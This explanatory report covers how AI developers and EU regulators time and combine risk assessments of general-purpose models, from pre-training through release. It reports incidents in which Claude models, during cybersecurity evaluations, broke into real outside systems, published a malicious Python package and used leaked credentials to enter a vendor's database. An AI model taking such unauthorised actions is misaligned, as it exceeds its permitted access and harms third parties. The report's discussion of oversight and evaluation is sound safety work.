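# Assessing the Overall Risk of a General-Purpose AI Model from Development through Deployment

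## Why an AI model's risk is assessed more than once

A general-purpose AI model, such as GPT-5, is a trained computer program that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many products. ChatGPT is one such product. It combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A developer trains a model in stages, uses it inside the company, releases it, gives it new tools and makes smaller versions of it. Any of these steps can make the model more or less dangerous, so regulators and developers assess its risk at several points and then have to combine the results into one judgement.

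In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a set of voluntary commitments that companies can use to show they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" for short) covers these risks. The Act, as presented on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. A systemic risk must also be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be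 able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies and users that starts with the model's developer.

Companies that sign the Code must always examine four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. They must also look for other such risks.

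### The stages of a model's life

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts and published in February 2026, describes how developers make these models. They first collect and clean data, then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which gives it its general abilities. Next, they train the model on narrower data or reward it for outputs they want, usually alternating this training with tests until the model meets their specification. They then add other software around it, such as filters that block harmful requests and "scaffolding" that lets the model plan and use tools.

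A developer often uses a model internally first, then may release it to chosen customers, and later to the general public. In a general release, the developer can keep the model on its own computers and let customers send requests through an API, a connection between their software and the model. Or it can publish the weights, the numbers set in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer updates the model for as long as it is on offer and eventually withdraws it. These stages overlap in practice, and EU duties apply throughout them, from the start of pre-training, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

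A hypothetical developer starts pre-training a model, M, in month 0, begins using it internally in month 6, releases it through an API in month 9, adds new tools in month 12 and releases a smaller version in month 15. A single assessment in month 8 would describe roughly the version of M that its first customers will use, but it would come two months after employees started using M and four months before the developer added the tools.

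### What changes between one assessment and the next

A model's risk is assessed more than once because systemic risks increase with its capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in its life. This reason appears in one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the law (Future of Life Institute, *Recital 110*).

A model's capabilities keep changing after its main training run ends. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training and from extra computing power at the time of use. The Chinese company DeepSeek used step-by-step reasoning from its model R1 to fine-tune another model, V3, reportedly for about $10,000. Systems from Google and OpenAI that use more computation on intermediate steps reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Capabilities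 also depend on the tools a model can use. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as one with systemic risk. M's risk could therefore be higher in month 12 than in month 9, even if its weights were identical.

A model's safeguards can also differ between testing and release. Anthropic (2026) examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that ship with released versions. Anthropic later found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and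 that a separate filter in its coding product would have blocked two of them. The same conduct can therefore succeed during testing but be blocked after release, so an assessment of the released product is a poor guide to the risk during testing.

The incidents also show that harm can occur before release. All four happened in evaluations that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. In the one that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real security vendor's database. Another incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. This is the company's own account,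 and it has engaged METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate. But the delay in finding the January incident is reason enough to assess risk again, because evidence about an early stage may turn up months later.

A model can also be stolen or misused before its release. Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking ability, was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap to argue that rules tied to release can miss real risks, because an employee could misuse the model or copy its weights in the meantime. Delaney and colleagues do not think an internal model is easier to steal than a public one, and it may even be harder, but the risk starts before release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*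 (2026) reports that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about their public releases. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that third-party evaluators have mostly worked through external interfaces before deployment, although the heads of leading AI companies have recently committed to hosting evaluators with employee-like access.

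After release, people the developer doesn't know use the model for their own purposes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyber operations, influence operations, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic's staff used what they learned to strengthen the safeguards. Testers can imitate some of these users before release, but they cannot know who will use the model or what those people will try. The Code therefore includes gradual release among its examples of safety measures, with developers widening access as they get monitoring results.

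Developers cannot reverse some release decisions after learning more about a model's risks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and withheld it from general release because of its ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic could widen or end that access later. If it had published the weights, it could not have recalled them, and users could have removed the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. An assessment before publishing weights therefore has to cover everything people might later do with the copies, while one before an API release can rely to some extent on the developer's ability to change or end access.

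### What repetition costs

Safety engineers generally assess risk, choose safeguards, and then assess the risk again. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which each risk evaluation guides the choice of safeguards, and which should continue after the product is on the market. The practical question is how often to repeat the assessment.

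A thorough evaluation is slow. Under the Code, an appropriate period for most systemic risks and methods is at least 20 business days. That is roughly a calendar month, so a developer that fully assessed M every month would finish one round just as the next was due. Evaluators also need expertise in the particular danger, computing budgets, engineering support and often a version of the model with few or no safeguards. Developers do not always allow 20 business days. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 before its public release, as Delaney and colleagues note. Tests also carry risks. The Claude break-ins all happened during evaluations, and under the Code, companies are to guard against the security risks of giving evaluators deeper access.

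Under the Code, scrutiny should match the risk at each point in the model's life, and companies do not have to redo earlier work that is still appropriate. They run quick checks at points fixed in advance and do the full assessment only before market release and for certain later changes. If M's new tools in month 12 let it run code on other computers, the developer would have to reassess the risk of cyberattacks, but it might reasonably keep its earlier results on M's knowledge of chemistry.

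The weakness in this arrangement is the word "appropriate", because the developer is the first to judge whether an old result still holds, and saves weeks of work by deciding that it does. Anthropic's experience suggests that even a careful developer can misjudge this, since Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of the real internet.

### What experts favoured in 2024

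Before the Code existed, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts, who rated 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful bias. The paper identified eight priority measures based on how strongly the experts agreed that each would work and how often they included it in their preferred combination. The table shows the lowest and highest agreement for each measure across the four risks, along with the nearest provision in the Code.

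| Measure | Experts agreeing | What became of it in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | Companies report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU supervisor, within 2 to 15 days |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% | Companies complete a full assessment before market release |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions |
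| Outside review of the company's own testing | 63–83% | Companies describe their testing to the AI Office |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | Companies tell staff about their policy and promise not to retaliate |
| Governance structures focused on risk | 59–79% | Companies assign responsibility and resources |
| Input and output filtering | 51–84% | The Code lists it as one example of a safeguard |
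| Limits on intolerable risk, set by a third party | 51–78% | Companies set their own limits in advance |

The last row shows where the Code is weakest compared with what the experts rated. They had rated red lines set by an outside party, which would halt development or deployment immediately. Under the Code, each company decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, sees some protection in the requirement that companies decide this in advance and not adjust their tolerance when a release is near. Whistleblower protection was also incomplete. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel because existing legal protection was limited.

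The survey measured opinion, and fewer than 8% of the experts worked in industry. It also asked them to make the generous assumption that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it. Staged release and risk assessment before training were both among the 27 measures, but neither made the top eight. The experts gave most weight to measures taken just before release and to incident reports. The Code kept both and added checks throughout development.

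### Three meanings of "aggregate"

Once a developer has several assessments of M, someone will ask for the aggregate risk. The phrase can mean three different totals.

One assessment covers all the stages together, including what could go wrong during M's internal use from month 6, after its release in month 9 and after it gets new tools in month 12. Small risks in each period can add up to a larger one over M's whole life. And if someone stole M's weights in month 7, an acceptable result in month 12 would not remove the risk from that theft.

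Risk is also totaled across a model's versions. By month 15 the developer offers both M and its smaller sibling, and it may keep a copy without safeguards for research. In the Code's glossary, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, "model" in risk assessment generally means all the versions that "in aggregate" make up the risk. These include the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use.

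The remaining total combines different kinds of harm. For example, M might help with both cyberattacks and mass manipulation. Under the Code, a company must find both each systemic risk and the "overall systemic risk" acceptable. A developer could examine every version of M at every stage for cyberattacks only and still not have assessed this total.

Pooling evidence about a single risk is different from all of these. Suppose a written test, a trial with novices and an exercise by expert testers each suggest a 2% chance that M will help someone cause an outbreak. The chance is still about 2%, and the developer now has better grounds for believing it. Adding the three figures to get 6% would count one danger three times. The opposite mistake is to average separate dangers. If M carries a 2% chance of a serious cyberattack and almost no chance of mass manipulation, the average is 1%, but the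 chance that at least one happens is still about 2%. Adding up separate dangers properly is harder, because they can share causes.

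## When the EU duty begins and ends, and whether internal use counts

The developer of M has to know which stages EU law covers before it can add up the risk from every stage. Some provisions of the AI Act suggest that the duty begins when training starts, and others suggest that it begins at release in month 9. The start date determines whether EU rules cover the three months of purely internal use from month 6.

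### What binds and what only guides

Article 55(1) contains the main duty, which applies to the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The provider is the company or body that develops or commissions the model and places it on the market under its own name. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. It must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it.

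The word "lifecycle" comes from the recitals, not Article 55(1). Recital 110 uses it to describe when systemic risks can arise. Under recital 114, providers should continuously assess and mitigate these risks, with appropriate measures along the whole lifecycle. Recital 115 extends this to cybersecurity, but only "if appropriate".

The recitals of the EU AI Act are not binding, unlike its articles. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union under which a recital can help to interpret a rule but cannot override one. A court could use recital 114 to read "development" in Article 55 as a period that starts with training, but the Commission could not fine a company for breaching the recital alone.

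The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. A company that rejects the Commission's reading should therefore expect to defend its own in court. Following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act.

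### The compute threshold and the two-week notice

Under Article 51, a model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, to train it. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the day the model meets the threshold or the day "it becomes known that it will".

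According to recital 112, developers allocate computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will reach the compute threshold. The European Commission concludes that a provider should estimate the total before it starts the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider should notify immediately, possibly before training begins. If the estimate is lower, the provider should track compute throughout the model's life and notify if the forecast rises above the threshold.

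The estimate includes all the compute that adds to the model's capabilities, such as fine-tuning and generating non-public training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. The estimate excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model from which a smaller model learns. A company could therefore train a small model on M's outputs and stay far below 10^25, even though the small model would inherit some of M's abilities. The Commission would have to designate the small model individually for the duty to apply.

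Suppose that before month 0, M's developer plans to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 1 × 10^24 for later training. The total, 9 × 10^24, is just under the 10^25 threshold, so no notice is due. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in such estimates, so the true figure could be as high as 9 × 1.3 = 11.7 × 10^24, which is over the threshold. In month 3, the developer decides to expand the later training to 4 × 10^24, which raises the forecast to 1.2 × 10^25. The developer has two weeks from that decision to send the Commission its estimate, to two significant figures, with a description of its method, even though pre-training is not finished. If the later training runs at a steady pace through months 4 and 5, the compute actually used will pass 10^25 at the start of month 5.

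The notice is due in month 3, but under paragraph 27 of the guidelines, the Article 55 duties start when the model meets a condition for the systemic-risk class, which for M is month 5. Yet paragraph 24 requires assessment throughout a lifecycle that starts in month 0. A developer that plans from the outset to exceed the threshold can satisfy both paragraphs by assessing from the first day. M's developer had no reason to assess that early. At most, one could reasonably expect it to start in month 3 and look back at what it has already trained.

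When it notifies the Commission, the developer can argue that M exceptionally presents no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safeguards to show this, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks that need continued assessment. But it can present evidence that M is less capable than the most advanced models, including actual or forecast benchmark results.

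That last argument may become common. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to change the threshold, which dates from 2023, but it had not committed to doing so. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. If the Commission raised the threshold above 1.2 × 10^25, M would lose its presumption of systemic risk without any change to the model.

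### How the Commission draws the lifecycle

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs before it are not part of the lifecycle. Everything the same provider then does to the model, or pays someone else to do, belongs to the same lifecycle, before and after release. M therefore remains the same model after the developer fine-tunes it in month 5 and retrains it to use new tools in month 12. The smaller version in month 15 probably also counts as the same model, if the developer makes it from M. The Code has its own way of counting versions, which matters more for the assessment itself.

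The broad definition stops a provider from escaping its duties by renaming an updated model. It also means that one model can change a great deal during its lifecycle, so an assessment of M from month 5 might be very inaccurate by month 15, even though M still counts as "the same model".

According to the Commission, assessment must be continuous. Under paragraph 24 of the guidelines, this may combine ongoing measures with "more comprehensive and thorough measures at regular intervals and before key decisions". For M, the key decisions would presumably include using it internally in month 6 and releasing it in month 9. The guidelines don't specify the intervals or the key decisions. They require only that measures be effective, adequate and proportionate to the risk. The Code sets out more precise steps for companies that have signed it.

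### What has changed since July 2025

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July. Most of it concerns high-risk AI systems, such as AI used in regulated products, and Articles 51, 52 and 55 are unchanged. The amendments to Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, deal with product law and data protection. Those to Article 3 cover the meaning of "safety component" and of small and mid-sized companies. The provisions at the centre of the dispute over internal use keep their 2024 wording, so the amendments did not settle it.

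One amendment removed the Commission's power under Article 56(6) to give a code of practice general validity throughout the EU, so paragraph 99 of the guidelines, which describes that power, is out of date. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines as it gains experience, but the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) showed no later version in May 2026.

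### When another company changes the model

The Commission applies a different rule to companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the company used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For M, that is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that does not know M's total and cannot estimate it can use a third of 10^25 instead, about 3.3 × 10^24. Above whichever threshold applies, the modified model counts as having systemic risk, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties.

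The threshold is set relative to the original model's training compute because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the values set in training) multiplied by the number of training examples. Under a fixed limit, someone who modestly changed a very large model could become a provider, while someone who completely overhauled a small one might not. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the one-third threshold.

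However, compute is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a modification makes a model. Although DeepSeek was modifying its own model, its $10,000 fine-tuning of V3 shows how cheaply a capable model can be improved. A customer with M's weights could train away M's refusals using a tiny fraction of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that this customer had significantly changed M's systemic risk, even though a company relying on the test would conclude that it had no duties.

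The Commission justifies the one-third test partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such large changes. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones, so M's developer should include in its own assessment the changes that others are likely to make to M with modest budgets. If customers fine-tune M through the API, the developer may itself count as the modifier, because it keeps control of the weights.

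### Duties before release

The Commission's start date appears to conflict with other parts of the Act. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before someone places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose AI models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before market placement. Under recital 97, the obligations should apply once a provider has placed its model on the market. A company could conclude that it has no obligations for M until month 9.

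Such a company can reasonably point out that Article 55 covers risks that stem from development but does not explicitly require anyone to assess them during development. On this reading, the developer would have to consider in month 9 whether someone stole M's weights in month 7, but the Act would not have required it to prevent the theft.

Article 52 is harder to reconcile with the view that no duty exists before release. The Commission must be notified when it becomes known that a model will pass the threshold, and recital 112 places that moment before the end of training. If every duty began at release, that wording would have no effect. The definition of a provider raises the same problem because it includes placing the model on the market. Read strictly, it would mean that M had no provider in month 3, and so nobody to send the notice. The company might reply that notification is an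 administrative step, and that legislators made only this step due before release. That reading is coherent, but it would give the Commission early warning of a model whose risks nobody yet has to assess.

The guidelines quote Article 3(63) in full without explaining how it fits with a lifecycle that starts at pre-training. In their transitional rules, however, the Commission expects notice from providers that are training a model, or planning to, "with a view to placing" it on the market. This suggests that the duties depend on whether the provider intends to release the model. The exclusions would then cover prototypes and experiments, while providers would have duties for a model meant for EU customers from the start of pre-training. Pistillo considers it unclear whether Article 2(8) exempts all the work before deployment, including pre-training and fine-tuning, or only some of it, such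 as early experiments.

The table compares the two readings for M.

| Month | Event | Commission's reading | Duties start at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pre-training begins | Lifecycle begins | No duty |
| 3 | Forecast passes 10^25 | Notice due within two weeks | Notice due within two weeks |
| 5 | Compute used passes 10^25 | Article 55 duties clearly apply | No further duty |
| 6 | Employees start using M | Assessment continues | Depends on whether internal use counts as market placement |
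| 9 | API release | Assessment continues, with fuller work beforehand | Article 55 duties begin |

The choice of reading matters less for evaluations than for security, incident reporting and internal use in the months before release, because a developer that must comply on the day of release has to start testing weeks earlier under either reading. For a model heading for the EU market, the Commission's reading seems better, mainly because Article 52 makes little sense without it. But that reading depends on the developer's plans, which the developer can change or keep vague.

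### Models that nobody outside the company uses

Suppose a US developer trains another model, N, with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and never releases it. Employees in California and Dublin use N to write code and help design later models. N's training compute is twenty times the threshold, but the developer does not intend to sell the model.

Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offers four arguments that the Act covers such cases. All four start from AI systems, meaning models combined with the software, interfaces and permissions that let people use them.

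The most direct argument that internal use counts relies on "putting into service", which Article 3(11) defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". If the developer builds N into a coding agent and gives it to employees in Dublin, it has arguably put that agent into service. The Act applies to providers wherever they are established, so it does not matter that the company is American.

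Pistillo also offers a broad reading of "placing on the market". The Act refers to supply for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and "commercial activity" has a wide meaning in other EU texts. One EU regulation includes use in a trader's own business. This argument is weaker, as Pistillo partly acknowledges. It stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase and almost erases the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. The Act also refers to use "on the Union market" in one definition and "in the Union" in the other, which suggests that the two phrases have different meanings.

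The remaining arguments depend on where people are. The Act applies to "deployers" in the EU, meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. Employees in Dublin, or the company's Irish office, could qualify. The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it, so it might apply if N ran only in California but the Dublin team used research it produced.

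#### From systems to models

None of this is enough on its own, because the duties in Article 55 attach to models. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market, not putting into service. Someone who thinks internal use isn't covered can argue that the legislators chose the narrower trigger deliberately.

Pistillo's best reply relies on recital 97, which says that a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. N's coding agent is such a system, so the developer would have placed N on the market by giving the agent to its employees. Companies rarely use a powerful model without tools and other software around it, so this reading would cover most internal use. Pistillo adds that it would be odd for the Act to cover an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not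 one built on N.

However, the same recital also provides that the obligations for models should not apply to purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this only in a footnote. He also cites the Commission's guidelines as listing use "for internal processes" among the examples of market placement, but he omits the condition in paragraph 53 that the processes must be essential for a product or service to third parties or affect the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines support covering some internal use, but much less than Pistillo's quotation implies.

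Much then depends on what N does. If the developer used N to screen job applicants in Dublin, it would affect their rights. If N wrote and maintained most of the code behind a chatbot that the company sells, N would be hard to call inessential to that product. Summarising staff meetings would probably not qualify. Designing future models is a less clear case, because the eventual product might be a year away and the company might have managed without N.

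Recital 97 also helps the case for coverage because it states that models with systemic risk, given their potential for serious harm, should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". On a generous reading, the exception for internal processes applies only to ordinary general-purpose models, so N cannot benefit from it. An opponent could answer that the "relevant" obligations are only those that begin with market placement. In any case, a recital cannot create a duty that the articles leave out.

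#### The research exceptions

Because using N to design new models is a kind of research, the developer might also rely on Article 2(6). It exempts AI systems and models whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development, provided that someone "specifically developed" them for such work and uses them for it.

Pistillo replies that the words "specifically" and "sole" make the exception narrow. A company that trains a model for coding, office work and research has not developed it solely for research. Recital 25 of the Act also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research aims to develop products or improve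 production.

Applied to AI, this would exempt a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study deception, and probably a model made only to study how neural networks work internally. It would not exempt a model that finds better training methods for the company's next product or makes the company's chips run more efficiently. N also serves product development, so it would not be exempt.

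Pistillo gives several limits to the comparison with chemicals. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, so size is an unreliable guide to whether work counts as scientific research. EU data protection law interprets scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. Purpose can be unclear, because a general discovery about how models learn may end up in a product a year later. The exception also has an open loophole because it covers systems "or" models. A company might put a general-purpose model inside a system built only for scientific research and claim that the system is exempt.

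Pistillo has a simpler answer to Article 2(8). The article's exclusion lasts only until someone places a model or system on the market *or puts it into service*. If giving the coding agent to employees counts as putting it into service, the exclusion ends that day. The argument is sound, but it depends on the disputed premise that internal use counts.

#### What the Code adds

Pistillo shows that the Code refers to internal use in several places. The Code's definition of "use" includes use by the company itself. In its report on a model, a company must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Companies may proceed with a model's development, release or use only if they find the risks acceptable.

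If the developer has signed the voluntary code, this closes much of the gap between months 6 and 9 for M. It helps less with N, because the code could not extend the Act to models that the Act does not cover, and a developer could sign in good faith while believing that N was never in scope.

The question was still open in September 2026, when Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, sensibly warned companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. The case for covering N is credible, but it relies on several linked definitions and a recital that can be read either way. It is strongest if N supports a product that people in the EU buy, and weakest if the company uses N only for its own research.

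### California's direct approach

Most of this argument does not arise under California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI. As enacted, the law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models, and to send summaries of their internal-use assessments to a state agency. N's developer would not have to work out whether an employee in Dublin is a deployer or whether a coding agent is essential to a product.

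The law would also cover N if every employee worked in California and no output ever reached Europe. Pistillo's arguments all depend on some link to the EU, so even on his reading, a company could avoid the EU duty by keeping a model and its results away from its European staff.

The Californian duty is narrower in other respects. Its definition of a frontier model starts at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure, so M would fall outside it. The duty on internal use applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns catastrophic risk, while the EU's definition of systemic risk also includes serious effects on fundamental rights. But a company that falls within those limits knows that its internal use counts.

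### When the duty ends

The Commission describes the lifecycle as running through a model's "development, market availability, and use", but gives no end date. For a model behind an API, the lifecycle presumably ends when the developer has closed access, stopped using the model internally and stopped building on it. Someone could still steal the stored weights after that, so under the Code companies keep up their security measures until they have securely deleted the weights or made them public.

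It is much harder to say when the duty ends if the weights have been published. If M's developer had put the weights online in month 9, people could still be running copies in ten years, and Article 55 covers risks from use without limiting this to the provider's own use. Taken literally, the duty would last as long as the copies did. The AI Office can order a provider to recall a model from the market, but this would only stop new downloads from sites that comply. The Act's exemptions for open-source models would not relieve the developer of the duty, because they do not apply to models with systemic risk.

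The most workable reading is that the duty continues but covers only what the provider can still do. Paragraph 24 of the guidelines allows for this by requiring effective and proportionate measures. M's developer could follow reports of misuse, test the old weights with new tools, warn the authorities and make different decisions about its next model. It could do little to reduce the risk from existing copies, which makes assessing that risk less useful.

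Providers that placed models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies the obligations to the models' whole lifecycle. Providers do not have to retrain a model where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. A developer that published the weights of a very advanced model in 2024 will therefore have to assess the model in 2027, even though it no longer controls it.

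A model can also leave the systemic-risk class while people are still using it. The most advanced models set the standard for high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission expects that standard to rise. If the Commission accepts a provider's argument that its model no longer belongs in the class, the special duties end on the day it informs the provider. A provider whose model the Commission designated individually can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can reverse its acceptance if the facts change substantially. Because the test compares a model with other models, M could leave the class because the others had improved, while remaining just as useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

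## Quick checks during development and the full assessment before release

The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) specifies much of the timing that the Commission's guidelines leave open. Under Measure 1.2, M's developer would run quick tests, often automated, from the training stage onwards and finish the full assessment just before month 9.

### Trigger points

The developer runs the quick tests at trigger points it sets in advance. It can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computing power the model uses to answer, or what tools the model has. Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, the developer describes and justifies its trigger points in a Framework, a standing document on how it assesses and reduces systemic risk. The developer must finalize the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two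 weeks before release.

M's notice is due within two weeks of the decision in month 3, so the Framework might not be final until well into month 4, after pre-training has ended. A company with a Framework from an earlier model would have trigger points from the start, but a newcomer could train most of M's abilities without any trigger points.

A quick test does not have to meet the standards for full evaluations. The developer can run it without outside evaluators and finish in an afternoon instead of 20 business days. If the result is worrying, the developer widens the assessment or goes straight to a full one. Incident reports and monitoring after release can also prompt either step.

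METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example list of trigger points. METR wrote this template for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code, and does not present it as a recommendation. The developer runs a quick check whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better training methods) doubles. It also runs one after each phase of later training, when new abilities show up on benchmarks, and before it gives new teams access, gives the model new tools, or lets the model run significant internal operations. Each check establishes how dangerous the model now is and which safeguards it needs. The template leaves a blank for the developer to justify its choice of trigger points.

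M's training shows why compute alone is a poor trigger for checks. Suppose pre-training uses a steady 2 × 10^24 FLOP a month and the developer makes its first check at 10^24. The next checks come at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^24, the last just as pre-training ends in month 4. Later training adds only half as much compute as pre-training used, so a rule based on doublings would require no more checks before release. Yet many recent improvements in AI models have come from later training. The developer therefore needs a check after each phase of it, however little compute the phase uses.

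Starting internal use in month 6 requires less assessment than releasing the model. Under Measure 4.2, a company may continue developing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, but before release it can decide this without a full assessment. M's developer could therefore let its employees use M based on quick checks alone. Those checks seem insufficient for a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview.

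### How far apart the checks can be

Developers need to check a model often enough that it cannot become unacceptably dangerous between checks. Suppose the model scores 50 on a cyberattack test and the developer treats 60 as unacceptable. The 10 points in between are its safety margin, an allowance for error and change. If the score rises by at most 4 points each time training compute doubles, it will take at least 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 doublings to use up the margin, so the developer needs to run the next check before compute has grown by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7.

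This assumes that the test revealed everything M could do. A quick test usually involves little elicitation, which is the technical work of bringing out a model's full abilities, for example with better prompts, tools or fine-tuning. If better elicitation could add 3 points, only 7 points remain for growth, so the check is due within 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75 doublings, or about 3.4 times the compute. In general, the check is due by the time compute has grown by a factor of 2^((m − e)/g), where m is the margin in points, e is the allowance for elicitation in points, and g is the most points the model could gain per doubling.

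If M scored 50 at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, at the start of month 1, the developer would have until late in month 5 without the elicitation allowance, but only until month 3 with it. Training also continues while staff run the test and decide what to do. If that takes two weeks, training uses another 10^24 FLOP or so, so the check has to start at 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 6.7 × 10^24.

The interval between checks also shrinks as M approaches the limit. If M scores 54 at the next check, the margin is 6 points, including 3 for elicitation. The following check is then due within 0.75 doublings of compute, or a factor of 1.7. A check at every doubling, as in METR's template, was frequent enough when M scored 50 but would now be too infrequent.

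Anthropic had a looser rule in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning triggered full testing. A fourfold increase is two doublings, which would use up 8 of M's 10 points and leave 2 for elicitation. The six-month limit usefully catches gradual improvement from fine-tuning that uses little compute.

The calculation assumes that growth is smooth. If M learned during a single doubling to chain the steps of an attack together, and gained 12 points as a result, it would pass the limit before the next check. The figure of 4 points per doubling comes from earlier models, so a new training method could make it wrong. A new tool could add points in a day without any training. More frequent checks would reveal a jump sooner, but the developer can only prepare for one by putting stronger safeguards in place before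 the scores are high enough to require them.

### Adding tests of behaviour

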